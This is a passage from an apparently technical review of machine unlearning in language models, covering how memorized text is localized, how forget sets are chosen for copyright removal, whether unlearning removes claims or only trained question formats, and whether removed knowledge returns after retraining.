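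Huang and colleagues then compared two versions of the 160-million-parameter model, one trained on the passages and one not. The unexposed version correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the exposed version reproduced. For the remaining tokens, they copied activations from the exposed version into the unexposed one. This could make the unexposed version produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four.

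In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the unexposed model used its own weights for that layer's calculation. Those weights had never been trained on the passage, so the calculation must have been part of general language processing. In a few early layers, the share was about 30%, which suggests that these layers hold some of the memorized information.

The experiments also point to different layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that one group linked memorization to the lower layers, while another reduced it by switching off attention in the highest ones. Merullo and colleagues edited layers about three quarters of the way through OLMo. Eichin and colleagues found the strongest effects in Pythia's lower layers, with some influence throughout the model.

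Part of the disagreement may come from requiring an exact match. Reciting a passage requires every token to be right, so damage almost anywhere in the model can stop it. If an edit gave each token an independent 5% chance of no longer being the model's top prediction, the model would recite only about 9% of its 48-token suffixes, although it would still predict 95% of the tokens correctly when given the true text before them. Stopping a recitation therefore doesn't show that the deleted weights held the passage. The token score that Bărbulescu and Triantafillou used would help distinguish a model that has lost the text from one that only fails to recite it in full.

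The two views also differ in whether they concern separating recitation from a model's other abilities or separating one memorized text from another. A single attention head might help a model recite every memorized passage, and disabling it would then achieve the first kind of separation. But that wouldn't help a developer who has to remove one newspaper's articles and keep the text of a public licence. When Wei and colleagues tried to remove half of Hubble's most repeated texts, they also damaged the model's memory of the other half, so the methods they tried could not separate one memorized text from another.

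Hubble's planted passages would allow a more direct test. A researcher could use half of the passages planted 64 times to choose which weights to delete, then measure suffix probabilities and token scores for both halves, with original and altered prompts. If evidence of memorization disappeared only for the first half, the deleted weights would be specific to those passages. If it disappeared for both, the weights would belong to a shared mechanism for recitation, and deleting them could not satisfy a request to remove a single text.

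## Turning a removal request into a set of training passages

The unlearning methods tested on memorized text all start from a list of passages. A music publisher would name a song instead, so someone would have to choose the passages. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) separates requests about a whole domain, such as Harry Potter, from requests about a single statement, such as Ron's age. For either kind, the forget set could contain only matching texts from the corpus, or it could also include paraphrases that may not occur in the corpus.

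Jha and colleagues call this choice forget set curation and built the CleanSlate benchmark to test it. CleanSlate covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg. After unlearning, a model should no longer reproduce a work's words but should still be able to answer questions about its content. The benchmark tests the latter with 12,088 questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

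A 200-character window moves along each work in steps of 10 characters to test what a model can reproduce. The model receives the first 100 characters of each window, and the window counts as extractable if the model gives the remaining 100 a probability of at least 0.001. At a probability of 0.001, a user would need about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the text. A work qualifies for removal if at least 5% of its windows are extractable.

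Different works qualify for different models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests of 200 books on 14 models. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from its opening words. Jha and colleagues therefore drew a separate list for each of their six models, using 50 works for five of them and all 38 that qualified for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

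### How a work spreads through a corpus

They searched for the works in three collections. Two come from OLMo 3's published data. One is about 11% of the pretraining mix, restricted to web pages on art and design, entertainment, history and geography, literature, and religion. The other is a 10-billion-token sample of the mid-training mix, which Ettinger and colleagues released for experiments that need less compute. OLMo 3 itself trained on a mix of 100 billion tokens at this stage. The third is a snapshot of the web from January 2025, with about 9 trillion tokens.

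To measure how far the works had spread, they used infini-gram mini to count exact matches in the mid-training sample and the web snapshot. For each work, they calculated

coverage at N = words inside an exact match of at least N words ÷ all words in the work.

If a review quotes six consecutive words of a 120-word song and the corpus contains nothing else from the song, coverage is 5% at N = 5 and zero at N = 7.

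Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" has a coverage of 94% at five words and 56% at 25 words in the mid-training sample, with matches in at least 147 documents. Lyric sites carry the full text, but Jha and colleagues also found parts of it in these places:

- a Python file on GitHub that stores the lyrics
- a *Baltimore Sun* report on a flash mob
- a programming answer on Stack Overflow that uses the lines as filler text
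- a food review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich
- a website of pick-up lines

A developer who put only the lyric pages in the forget set would miss all of these. Lyrics can also spread quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and matches of 50 words or more already covered the whole song in the January 2025 snapshot. Some of those matches occurred at least 10,000 times.

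Short matches are weaker evidence of a copy, since any large corpus contains many five-word phrases from almost any English text. The mid-training sample contains at least one such phrase from 98.6% of the works. The search also misses some text, because a change in capitalization or spacing breaks a match.

Some matches are older than the work. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the cut-off date of OLMo 3's data, but its coverage at seven words is about 20% because it quotes a poem from 1910. A developer who put every match for the song in the forget set would be trying to remove the poem too. For other songs released after the cut-off, the matching text came from forums, reviews, religious writing and instruction-tuning data.

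### Four ways to choose the passages

Jha and colleagues built four forget sets for each model. For two of them, they used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They cut the documents into segments of up to 2,000 characters and kept the 100 best matches for each work, taking one set from the pretraining data and the other from the mid-training data. For a third set, they used infini-gram mini to find the 100 longest exact matches in the mid-training data.

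They then cut the retrieved text into windows of 200 characters and kept at most 128 per work, spread over several documents so that one much-copied page would not dominate. Windows from the exact-match search had to include the middle of the matching text. BM25 windows could come from anywhere in a segment, so they could include unrelated text, such as the rest of a food review that quotes a chorus.

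The fourth set requires no search because it contains every window of the requested works' own text, the same windows the test uses. Jha and colleagues regard it as a check on their evaluation rather than a practical way to choose passages. A publisher could easily supply the lyrics, though, so a developer could build such a set. The main problem is that the test then uses exactly the prompts the model was trained on. Huang and colleagues showed how much text altered prompts can recover from models that no longer respond to the original ones.

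### Suppression and its effect on other works

The first experiment used SimNPO on all six models, with WikiText articles as the retain set. The table shows how far the number of extractable windows fell in the requested works and in all other works. A perfect result would be a 100% drop for the requested works and no drop for the others.

| Model | BM25 passages from pretraining data: requested works | Other works | The works' own text: requested works | Other works |
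|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 51.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.1% | 100.0% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-9B | 14.6% | 14.9% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.3% | 38.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.0% | 2.9% | 100.0% | 72.2% |
| OLMo-3-32B | 43.1% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| **Average** | **21.4%** | **23.4%** | **99.4%** | **86.3%** |

The other two searches gave similar averages. Only OLMo-3-32B lost clearly more of the requested works than of the others with all three searches, and the difference was 8 to 12 points. The smaller OLMo model hardly changed, although it had trained on much the same data. So the retrieved passages did not always work, even when the searched corpus closely matched the model's training data.

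Using the works' own text also produced a larger training set. For OLMo-3-32B, it had 67,323 windows, compared with 2,737 from the BM25 search of the pretraining data. Training made the same number of passes over each set, so the larger one led to about 25 times as many training steps. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the sets for size. Cutting the larger set to 2,737 windows would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of passages.

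They then ran UNDIAL and RMU with the same forget sets on three of the models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each cell in the next table gives the average reduction for the requested works, followed by the reduction for the others.

| Source of the passages | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| BM25, mid-training data | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
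| Exact matches, mid-training data | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| The works' own text | 100.0% / 84.9% | 100.0% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

With the same BM25 passages from the pretraining data, average suppression was 10.5% under SimNPO and 98.2% under UNDIAL. Those passages were enough for UNDIAL, but a verifier who had seen only the SimNPO result might have concluded that the search had found the wrong ones.

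SimNPO and UNDIAL were run with different settings, so the comparison doesn't show that UNDIAL's formula caused the difference in results. SimNPO made one pass over the data and gave the forget loss an eighth of the retain loss's weight. UNDIAL made two passes and weighted the two losses equally. Running SimNPO with two passes and equal weights would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of its settings.

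RMU's results differed so much across the three models that its averages describe none of them well. Using the passages BM25 retrieved from the pretraining data, RMU removed 97% of the extractable windows from Llama and almost none from the other two. In the same run, Llama's accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 65% to zero, so RMU also damaged abilities unrelated to song lyrics.

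Damage to other abilities varied widely even with the same forget set. When that set was the works' own text, SimNPO lowered Llama's BBH accuracy by 38 points, while UNDIAL lowered it by less than one. But when Jha and colleagues doubled the request to 100 works, SimNPO lowered it by only 2 points, so the larger drop may not be typical. SimNPO also lowered Qwen's accuracy on questions about the works by 22 points from 35%, which means Qwen lost facts that the request was meant to leave alone.

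### Why unrelated works disappear

Jha and colleagues say other works were lost because the passages that support one song also support many others. Another possible cause is that the retain set was made of encyclopedia articles, so nothing in the training protected other lyrics. The methods may also weaken recitation in general, as Wei and colleagues' results with Hubble suggest.

The published results don't separate these explanations. One way to separate them is to sort the other works by how much text they share with the forget set. If works with no long matches disappear as often as the rest, shared text can't be the main reason.

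Repeating the unlearning with passages from 50 unrelated songs would also help. If the requested works became just as hard to extract, the choice of passages would have made little difference. *OriginBlame* (2026) includes a similar control in its experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, comparing random forget sets with sets of the same size chosen by tracing individual records.

### Whether a matching passage caused the output

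Jha and colleagues found that a model often reproduces the parts of a work that have the most matches in the corpus, such as the chorus of "Rocket Man", but they do not claim that those matches caused the output. A chorus also repeats within the song, so the prompt may already contain the words the model has to produce. "Drive", a song by The Weeknd, is newer than both Llama-3.1-8B and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, yet both give high probabilities to the repetitive parts of its chorus. A verifier who found one of those lines on an older web page could easily mistake the page for the source.

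Successful suppression also doesn't show that the model trained on the passages used. Jha and colleagues searched OLMo 3's data for every model, although it isn't the training record for the Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Nemotron models. Using the BM25 passages from the pretraining data, UNDIAL removed 100% of the extractable windows from Llama and 97% from Qwen, compared with 98% from OLMo-3-7B. The passages apparently need to resemble the text requested for removal, whether or not the model trained on those copies.

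*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) offers further evidence for this. Its experiments tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels using either excerpts from the books or synthetic textbook chapters about them. The textbook chapters worked better, even though they were written for the experiment and no model could have learned the story from them.

For the OLMo models, a match in the searched data shows that the text was available in their published training mixes. A missing match is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because the search covered only about a tenth of each mix and none of the long-document or post-training data. If the mid-training sample is random, it would miss about nine out of ten passages that occur once in the full mix. The pretraining sample included only web pages on five topics, so it left out the mix's separate collection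 of program code, which can also contain lyrics.

Deleting the text and retraining gives stronger evidence of cause. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and a corpus of 33.6 billion tokens. They collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could produce from the first, deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained new models. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the sequences, so the exact copies mattered for most of the original set. The researchers checked some of the sequences that the new models still completed and found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed.

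The model could still complete about 1% of the sequences after every stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with them was deleted. These were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the exact text. A verifier should leave such passages out of a forget set because there may be no source to remove.

The same researchers also showed that a model can learn a text that an exact search of its training data would miss. They made up to 2,000 altered versions of each of several recent texts and fine-tuned models on those versions. In one test, they replaced about half of the original tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original text, although each version contained only short fragments of it. The researchers made these changes deliberately, but misspelled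 transcripts and partial quotations can have a similar effect.

Retraining a large model for every suspected source would take too much computation. Influence functions instead use gradients to estimate how an output would differ if a given document had been absent from training. Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, consider even these calculations too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Recording where each training example came from, as *OriginBlame* proposes, takes less computation and would let a developer find everything taken from a publisher's own pages. That record alone would not identify the food review as another source of the chorus.

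## Whether a claim is removed or only the questions used in unlearning

People can state or ask about a fact in many ways. A forget set covers only some of them, and unlearning may not affect the rest. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained a model to refuse questions about famous people. The training had less effect the more a question's format differed from the one used in training. The probability of the right answer fell by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on ordinary text about the same people lowered the probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions but only 20% on multiple-choice ones. Ye, Zhang and Wu attribute that gap to the form of the answer, because a multiple-choice question asks for a letter such as "A", which the training had never made less probable.

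To check whether unlearning removed a claim or only the answers to certain questions, a verifier can write two separate sets of questions about the same claims, unlearn one set and test the model on both. If the claim is that the marine biologist Henrik Aldersund grew up in Bergen, one set might ask where he grew up and the other which marine biologist grew up in Bergen. If the model fails only the questions used in unlearning, it has probably kept the fact. If it fails both sets, the verifier still needs a utility test to rule out general damage to the model.

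### Questions about scientific papers

Paul and colleagues built their benchmark, SciUnlearn, on this design. They chose scientific claims because a model can keep repeating a claim after later research has overturned it. They drew three groups of papers from Dolma: computer science papers from 2018 to 2022, medical papers, and papers that journals retracted after 2024.

GPT-5 extracted up to five claims from each paper. For each claim, the researchers generated two questions in each of four formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason. An assertion–reason question gives a statement and a reason, and the model must judge whether each is true and whether the reason explains the statement. The researchers put the questions to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and kept those where its answer was close enough to the reference. This left 170 claims from 76 computer science papers,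 127 from 78 medical papers and 141 from 91 retracted papers.

The questions fall into two sets, each with 536 questions in computer science. One group of retain questions covers background information from the same papers, and the other covers claims from a closely related paper that each of those papers cites.

The table shows the share of exact matches before and after gradient difference. For the retracted papers, the article's text and its table are inconsistent about whether the researchers changed all the weights or used LoRA.

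| Papers, set used in unlearning | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, set 1 (LoRA) | 94.2% → 58.2% | 89.2% → 88.2% |
| Computer science, set 1 (all weights) | 94.2% → 55.6% | 89.2% → 87.1% |
| Computer science, set 2 (all weights) | 89.2% → 53.9% | 94.2% → 92.4% |
| Medicine, set 1 (all weights) | 78.6% → 35.8% | 66.0% → 61.1% |
| Medicine, set 2 (all weights) | 66.0% → 32.3% | 78.6% → 68.8% |
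| Retracted, set 1 | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 78.5% |
| Retracted, set 2 | 84.6% → 44.1% | 87.9% → 54.9% |

In the first row, the model lost 193 correct answers on the questions used in unlearning and only five on the others. More of the effect carried over to the other questions in medicine, most of all when set 2 of the retracted papers was the forget set. In that run, exact match on the other questions fell by 33 points but ROUGE-L fell by only 12, so many of the new answers stayed close to the reference wording. However, an assertion–reason answer can differ from the reference by only a word or two and still be wrong.

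One further run, which used LoRA and set 2 of the computer science questions, seems to contradict the pattern. Exact match fell by 6 points on set 2 and by 16 points on set 1. The larger fall may be a reporting error, because the paper's breakdown by format lists only 45 errors among the 536 questions in set 1, which would mean 92% were correct.

Paul and colleagues also found that the computer science papers with errors in both sets after unlearning tended to have fewer citations. They suggest that well-cited claims are harder to remove because the literature repeats them in many places. That would agree with Krishnan and colleagues' findings on frequent facts. However, the analysis treats every error as forgetting, even though the model missed about 58 of the questions in set 2 before unlearning. Searching the corpus would also measure repetition more directly than counting citations.

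An abstract of the same work under an earlier title, *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?*, describes scientific claims as fundamentally harder to unlearn than standard facts. But the experiments didn't test standard facts for comparison, and Krishnan and colleagues found that such facts survived unlearning in the same way.

### Answers that the format gives away

The errors after gradient difference on set 1 of the computer science questions differ greatly by format:

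| Format | Errors in set 1 (used in unlearning) | Errors in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% |
| True/false | 67% | 0% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 39% | 17% |
| Assertion–reason | 51% | 18% |

An error rate of 67% on true/false questions is worse than chance, so the model hadn't simply forgotten the claims. In Paul and colleagues' published examples, the first true/false question about a claim is a true statement and the second is false. If the whole benchmark follows this order and the first questions went into set 1, the right answer is always "True" in set 1 and always "False" in set 2. Unlearning set 1 with gradient difference would then make the model less likely to answer "True" in general. It would do badly on set 1 and perfectly on set 2, whatever it knew about the papers. When the researchers unlearned set 2 instead, the model made one error on the 101 true/false questions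 in set 1 and 50 on those in set 2.

Assertion–reason questions may have the same fault. In the published examples, the first answer is that the reason explains the assertion, and the second is that the reason is false. After unlearning, the model often denied that a true reason explained a true assertion. Paul and colleagues interpret this as damage to the model's understanding of how concepts relate, but a penalty on the phrase "R explains A" would have the same effect. Among the retain questions about background information, the model also got 62% of the assertion–reason questions wrong, but none of the 129 multiple-choice questions.

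These two formats account for 154 of the 224 errors in set 1. In multiple choice, the right letter varies, so a bias towards one answer can cause fewer errors. The model still answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions used in unlearning correctly, so the method may have removed little even from the questions it trained on. Putting true and false versions of each claim in both sets would show how much of the gap comes from the answer labels. Ettinger and colleagues dropped yes/no tests from their evaluation of Olmo 3 because models usually switched between the two answers.

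Open-ended questions have no fixed labels. On 50 such questions about the computer science claims, gradient difference raised the average loss per token from 1.39 to 2.59. The probability of a typical token in the right answer thus fell from 25% to about 7%, which suggests that the effect reached beyond the original questions. But Paul and colleagues report no open-ended questions about other papers. In the LoRA run on set 1, accuracy on the background questions fell from 83% to 72%, so general damage could explain part of the rise in loss.

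### Whether the training was too weak

Some runs barely changed the model. For example, NPO without a retain loss, applied to all the weights with set 1, only lowered accuracy on set 1 from 94.2% to 89.6%, so its failure to affect set 2 is weak evidence that unlearning removes only the questions it used.

Other runs were stronger. SimNPO with a retain loss cut accuracy on set 2 from 89.2% to 46.1%, while accuracy on set 1 fell only from 94.2% to 92.4%. Random guessing would score about 36%, assuming four possible answers to each assertion–reason question and two to each fill-in-the-blank question, as in the published examples. The model therefore lost most of its advantage over guessing on set 2 but almost none on set 1. Weak training doesn't explain this lack of transfer in computer science, and neither does LoRA, since changing all the weights gave nearly the same result.

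The settings make the two directions hard to compare. For gradient difference, Paul and colleagues list 50 passes over set 1 but only 10 over set 2, at half the learning rate. They chose settings to avoid forgetting too much. Repeating the runs at several unlearning strengths and plotting accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other would show whether transfer begins once the model's accuracy nears chance.

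### Whether the model had read the papers

Paul and colleagues sampled from Dolma, which took its academic papers from a collection called peS2o. Ettinger and colleagues replaced peS2o when they built the data for Olmo 3. They crawled 238 million academic PDFs, with a cut-off of December 2024, and filtered them down to about 100 million. They also included arXiv papers up to April 2023. Open-access papers from 2018 to 2022 could easily be in this newer data, but their presence in Dolma doesn't prove it. Searching Olmo 3's training mix would show whether each paper is included.

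Paul and colleagues offer indirect evidence of exposure. The model's average loss was 0.24 (a typical token probability of 79%) on benchmark samples from Dolma and 3.88 (2%) on 97 samples from papers published in 2025.

This gap is too large to reflect exposure alone. A model that guessed evenly between four letters would have a loss of 1.39, and one that guessed evenly between "True" and "False" would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 3.88 means the model was confidently wrong on many of the newer samples or those samples had a different form. The benchmark's filter had also removed many of the questions OLMo got wrong. Unless the 2025 samples went through the same filter, the Dolma samples would have a lower loss even if the model had read neither group of papers.

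A fairer comparison needs similar papers on both sides. Researchers usually report such comparisons as an AUC, the chance that a membership test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it:

AUC = P(member's score > non-member's score) + ½ · P(equal scores).

If three members score 9, 7 and 3 and two non-members score 5 and 2, the member has the higher score in five of the six member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

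*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) compared 268 papers from OLMo 2's training data with 268 that the model had not trained on. The two groups were matched to have similar vocabulary and average dates a day apart. The membership tests had an average AUC of only 0.52, and the generally more effective ones averaged 0.50. Without the matching, the AUC of one test rose by 0.28, so a difference between older and newer papers can look like evidence of training. Shi and colleagues tested the text of papers that each occurred about once in the data, so a claim repeated across many papers might still leave a detectable trace.

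Some of the questions also seem answerable without the paper. One claim is that training a multilingual model on English job titles improves its ranking of job skills in English but worsens it in other languages. A fill-in-the-blank question calls this a "trade-off" and offers "worse non-English performance" or "unchanged non-English performance", but only the first option would make it a trade-off.

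Paul and colleagues put the options of ten multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders to rule out guessing from the position of the answer. The model got 227 of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 114 after. This shows that it wasn't relying on a favourite letter, but a model that worked out the most plausible option would also pass. The model's accuracy on questions written in the same way about the 2025 papers would show how many it can answer without having read the source.

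### Membership tests after unlearning

Paul and colleagues also tested the unlearned models with Min-K%, a membership test that averages the log-probability of the least probable 20% of an answer's tokens. They compared the questions in each set with unrelated questions not used in the unlearning, and treated an AUC near 0.5 as a sign of success. They also measured how much unlearning had raised the average loss. The table shows the results for gradient difference on OLMo.

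| Set used in unlearning | AUC, that set | AUC, other set | Rise in loss, that set | Rise in loss, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, set 1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 2.89 | 0.57 |
| Computer science, set 2 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 3.17 | 0.29 |
| Medicine, set 1 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 7.84 | 0.36 |
| Medicine, set 2 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 6.61 | 0.93 |
| Retracted, set 1 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 3.53 | 0.15 |
| Retracted, set 2 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 4.68 | 0.33 |

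The loss rose far more on the questions used in unlearning, which suggests that the effect was mostly local. It wasn't entirely local, because a rise of 0.57 cuts a typical token's probability to 57% of its former value. Exact match can miss a change of that size.

The AUCs are harder to interpret. Paul and colleagues report no AUCs from before unlearning, so the 0.73 on the other set could be close to its starting value. An AUC of 0.5 is the right target only if a model that had read none of the papers would find both groups of questions equally easy, which the filter makes unlikely. The AUC of 0.39 in medicine means the answers had become less probable than answers to unrelated questions, a sign of over-unlearning.

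The Min-K% test adds little on the questions used in unlearning, because it measures the same answer probabilities that the method was lowering. For a short answer such as "True", the Min-K% score is essentially the log-probability of that word. A verifier would learn more by running the test on sentences from the papers, which the unlearning never used.

### The same questions on Llama

Paul and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose training data Meta has not published. Before unlearning, Llama answered 93.7% of the computer science questions in set 1, close to OLMo's 94.2%, even though the researchers had selected those questions using OLMo's answers. Llama may have trained on the same papers, or both models may be able to work out many of the answers.

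In computer science, unlearning set 1 of the questions again left set 2 intact. With NPO and a retain loss, accuracy on set 2 even rose, from 77.6% to 86.4%. But in medicine, unlearning set 1 with the same method reduced accuracy on both sets, from 71.9% to 26.7% on set 1 and from 56.5% to 15.4% on set 2. On the retracted papers, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 33.1% on set 1 and from 76.2% to 12.8% on set 2.

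These are the clearest cases of transfer in the study, but they don't establish that Llama lost the claims. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 65% to 47% in the medical run and to 51% in the other, so the damage extended beyond the targeted claims. Scores of 13% and 15% are also well below what guessing should give, which suggests that the model was avoiding right answers or no longer answering in the required form. Accuracy on the medical retain questions rose, but the method had probably trained Llama on them.

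A broader forget set might help a method remove the claim itself. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes attempts to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Models trained on a narrow dataset seemed to have forgotten the subject when tested on that dataset, but a broader benchmark called SUITE showed that much of the knowledge remained. Training on SUITE's data improved the results of every method except RMU. Some of that gain may come from training on questions closer to the test, so a verifier who broadens the forget set still has to keep some forms of question out of it for testing.

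## Whether removed knowledge returns after further training

Even a wider range of test questions shows only how a model answers at the time of testing. People often fine-tune a model after unlearning, which can bring back supposedly forgotten material. In a relearning test, the verifier deliberately trains the unlearned model a little further, then asks about the removed facts again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a case in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. After further training on five examples from the retain set, the score rose to 62.4%.

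### What the retraining data contain

Researchers have retrained unlearned models on the forget set, on other facts from the same removed group, and on unrelated text. The same rise in accuracy means something different for each kind of training data.

Retraining on the forget set supplies the answers, so a high score afterwards is no evidence that the model had kept them. Instead, some researchers measure how quickly the answers return, assuming that a model relearns faster if some trace is left. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this measure has no reliable baseline. If the answers return after 30 training steps, the verifier doesn't know how many steps a model with no trace would have needed.

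Further training on unrelated text can't supply the removed answers, so if the model gives them afterwards and couldn't have guessed them, it must have kept them. If the answers don't return, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about marine biologists may keep doing so after training on recipes.

Retraining on other facts from the removed group is more likely to undo such a habit, and it still withholds the answers that the verifier tests. Suppose a developer tries to remove 100 facts, each of which has a question with four options. The verifier picks 80 facts at random for retraining and keeps the other 20 for the test. The results might look like this:

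| Model | Right answers on the 20 test facts |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| After unlearning | 5 |
| After retraining on the other 80, if the model had only suppressed the facts | 17 |
| After retraining on the other 80, if the facts were gone | about 5 |

Guessing would get five of the 20 questions right on average. The retraining encourages the model to answer this kind of question again but contains none of the 20 answers, so a score of 17 means the model still held most of them. Recovering answers that were left out of the retraining is called held-out recovery. If the verifier had retrained the model on all 100 facts, even a model with no trace of them could have scored 20.

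With only 20 test facts, a model that guesses would get nine or more right about 4% of the time. The verifier can repeat the test four more times, holding out a different 20 facts each time, so that every fact is tested once.

The inference fails if the 80 facts help the model predict the other 20. If one of the 80 is that Henrik Aldersund's twin sister grew up in Bergen, the model could infer that he grew up there too. The facts therefore have to be independent of each other.

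### Retraining on four fifths of the removed facts

Deeb and Roger built their experiment on this design. They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, and the training texts said so, a model that had truly lost the year should end up with the same weights after unlearning, apart from chance variation. In symbols,

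I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after training, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they use accuracy on held-out facts as an estimate.

Deeb and Roger assembled four sets of questions for Llama 3 8B: the years of major 20th-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated fields, WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed, and randomly generated names with random birth years. The model had learned the information in the first three sets in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years by fine-tuning.

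They tried to remove each set with gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences. They then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions from the removed set and tested it on another 157, and ran this twice with different test questions. Their measure is

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

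For the facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates what the model kept, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 36% from guessing. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also chose the learning rate and number of passes that gave the best score on the test questions, which inflates the scores a little. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still there. The model also recovered most of its accuracy on the event dates after they applied RMU so strongly that retain accuracy fell to 25%, so the recovery wasn't simply a result of unlearning too gently.

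To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, they created a model that they knew still contained it. They taught Llama a set of random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied gradient difference only to the second half, which left whatever the first half had stored intact. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

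### Birthdays that did not come back

In the first version of the paper, the fine-tuned birthdays also returned in the main experiment. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but it fell below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers. The results for the pretrained facts did not depend on this dataset.

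A rate below 35% is close to the lowest possible on this test, since guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25% if the fine-tuned model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on the test questions was 31.2%. The two methods therefore left little or nothing that this test could detect. Retraining did recover birthdays in the layer experiment, so it can reveal them when they remain.

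Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays disappeared, unlike the pretrained facts, because fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. The birthdays were also the last thing the model had learned, and it had learned them from a small, uniform dataset. A pretrained fact may come from thousands of differently worded texts, so a method that trains on a few sentences could miss much of what supports it. That would fit the finding by Krishnan and colleagues that frequent facts are harder to remove, but outsiders can't check how often a fact appeared in Llama's training data.

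The model may also have reconstructed some of the pretrained facts. One question is about the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as options. If unlearning removed this date but not the facts that Franco died in 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him, the model could infer the answer. Nothing else in the training data would help it infer the birth year of a randomly generated person. Deeb and Roger chose facts that they considered hard to infer from one another, but they could test this directly only for the birthdays, because no Llama model was trained without the historical events.

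The retain sets also differed, with MMLU questions used for the birthdays and educational web pages for the event dates and WMDP. Some of those pages may have mentioned the facts to be removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the targeted MMLU facts also returned, and their retain set came from other MMLU fields.

The experiment used only one fine-tuned dataset, so its results can't establish which of these explanations is correct. They do show that a method's success at removing recently fine-tuned facts, as tested by benchmarks such as TOFU, is poor evidence that it will remove pretrained ones.

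### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that in many relearning tests, researchers add information to the model and then count it as recovered. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Microsoft had released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model couldn't have been trained on facts about these authors. Its accuracy on the other questions still rose significantly.

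A verifier who ran the same test on an unlearned model would have mistaken that rise for the recovery of removed knowledge on held-out questions. The model had presumably learned patterns that the questions share, such as the kind of option that tends to be right. Each author has ten questions, so if the researchers split the set by question rather than by author, the model could also have learned something about the authors in the test questions.

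Besides holding facts back, the verifier therefore has to give the same retraining to a model that never knew the facts and subtract whatever that model gains. For the random birthdays, the control model scored at most 31.2%, so the retraining taught almost nothing about the test answers. A similar control on TOFU would have exposed the problem that Feng and colleagues found. Their objection is decisive against tests without such a control, but it doesn't explain why facts return when the retraining data could not have helped the model guess them.

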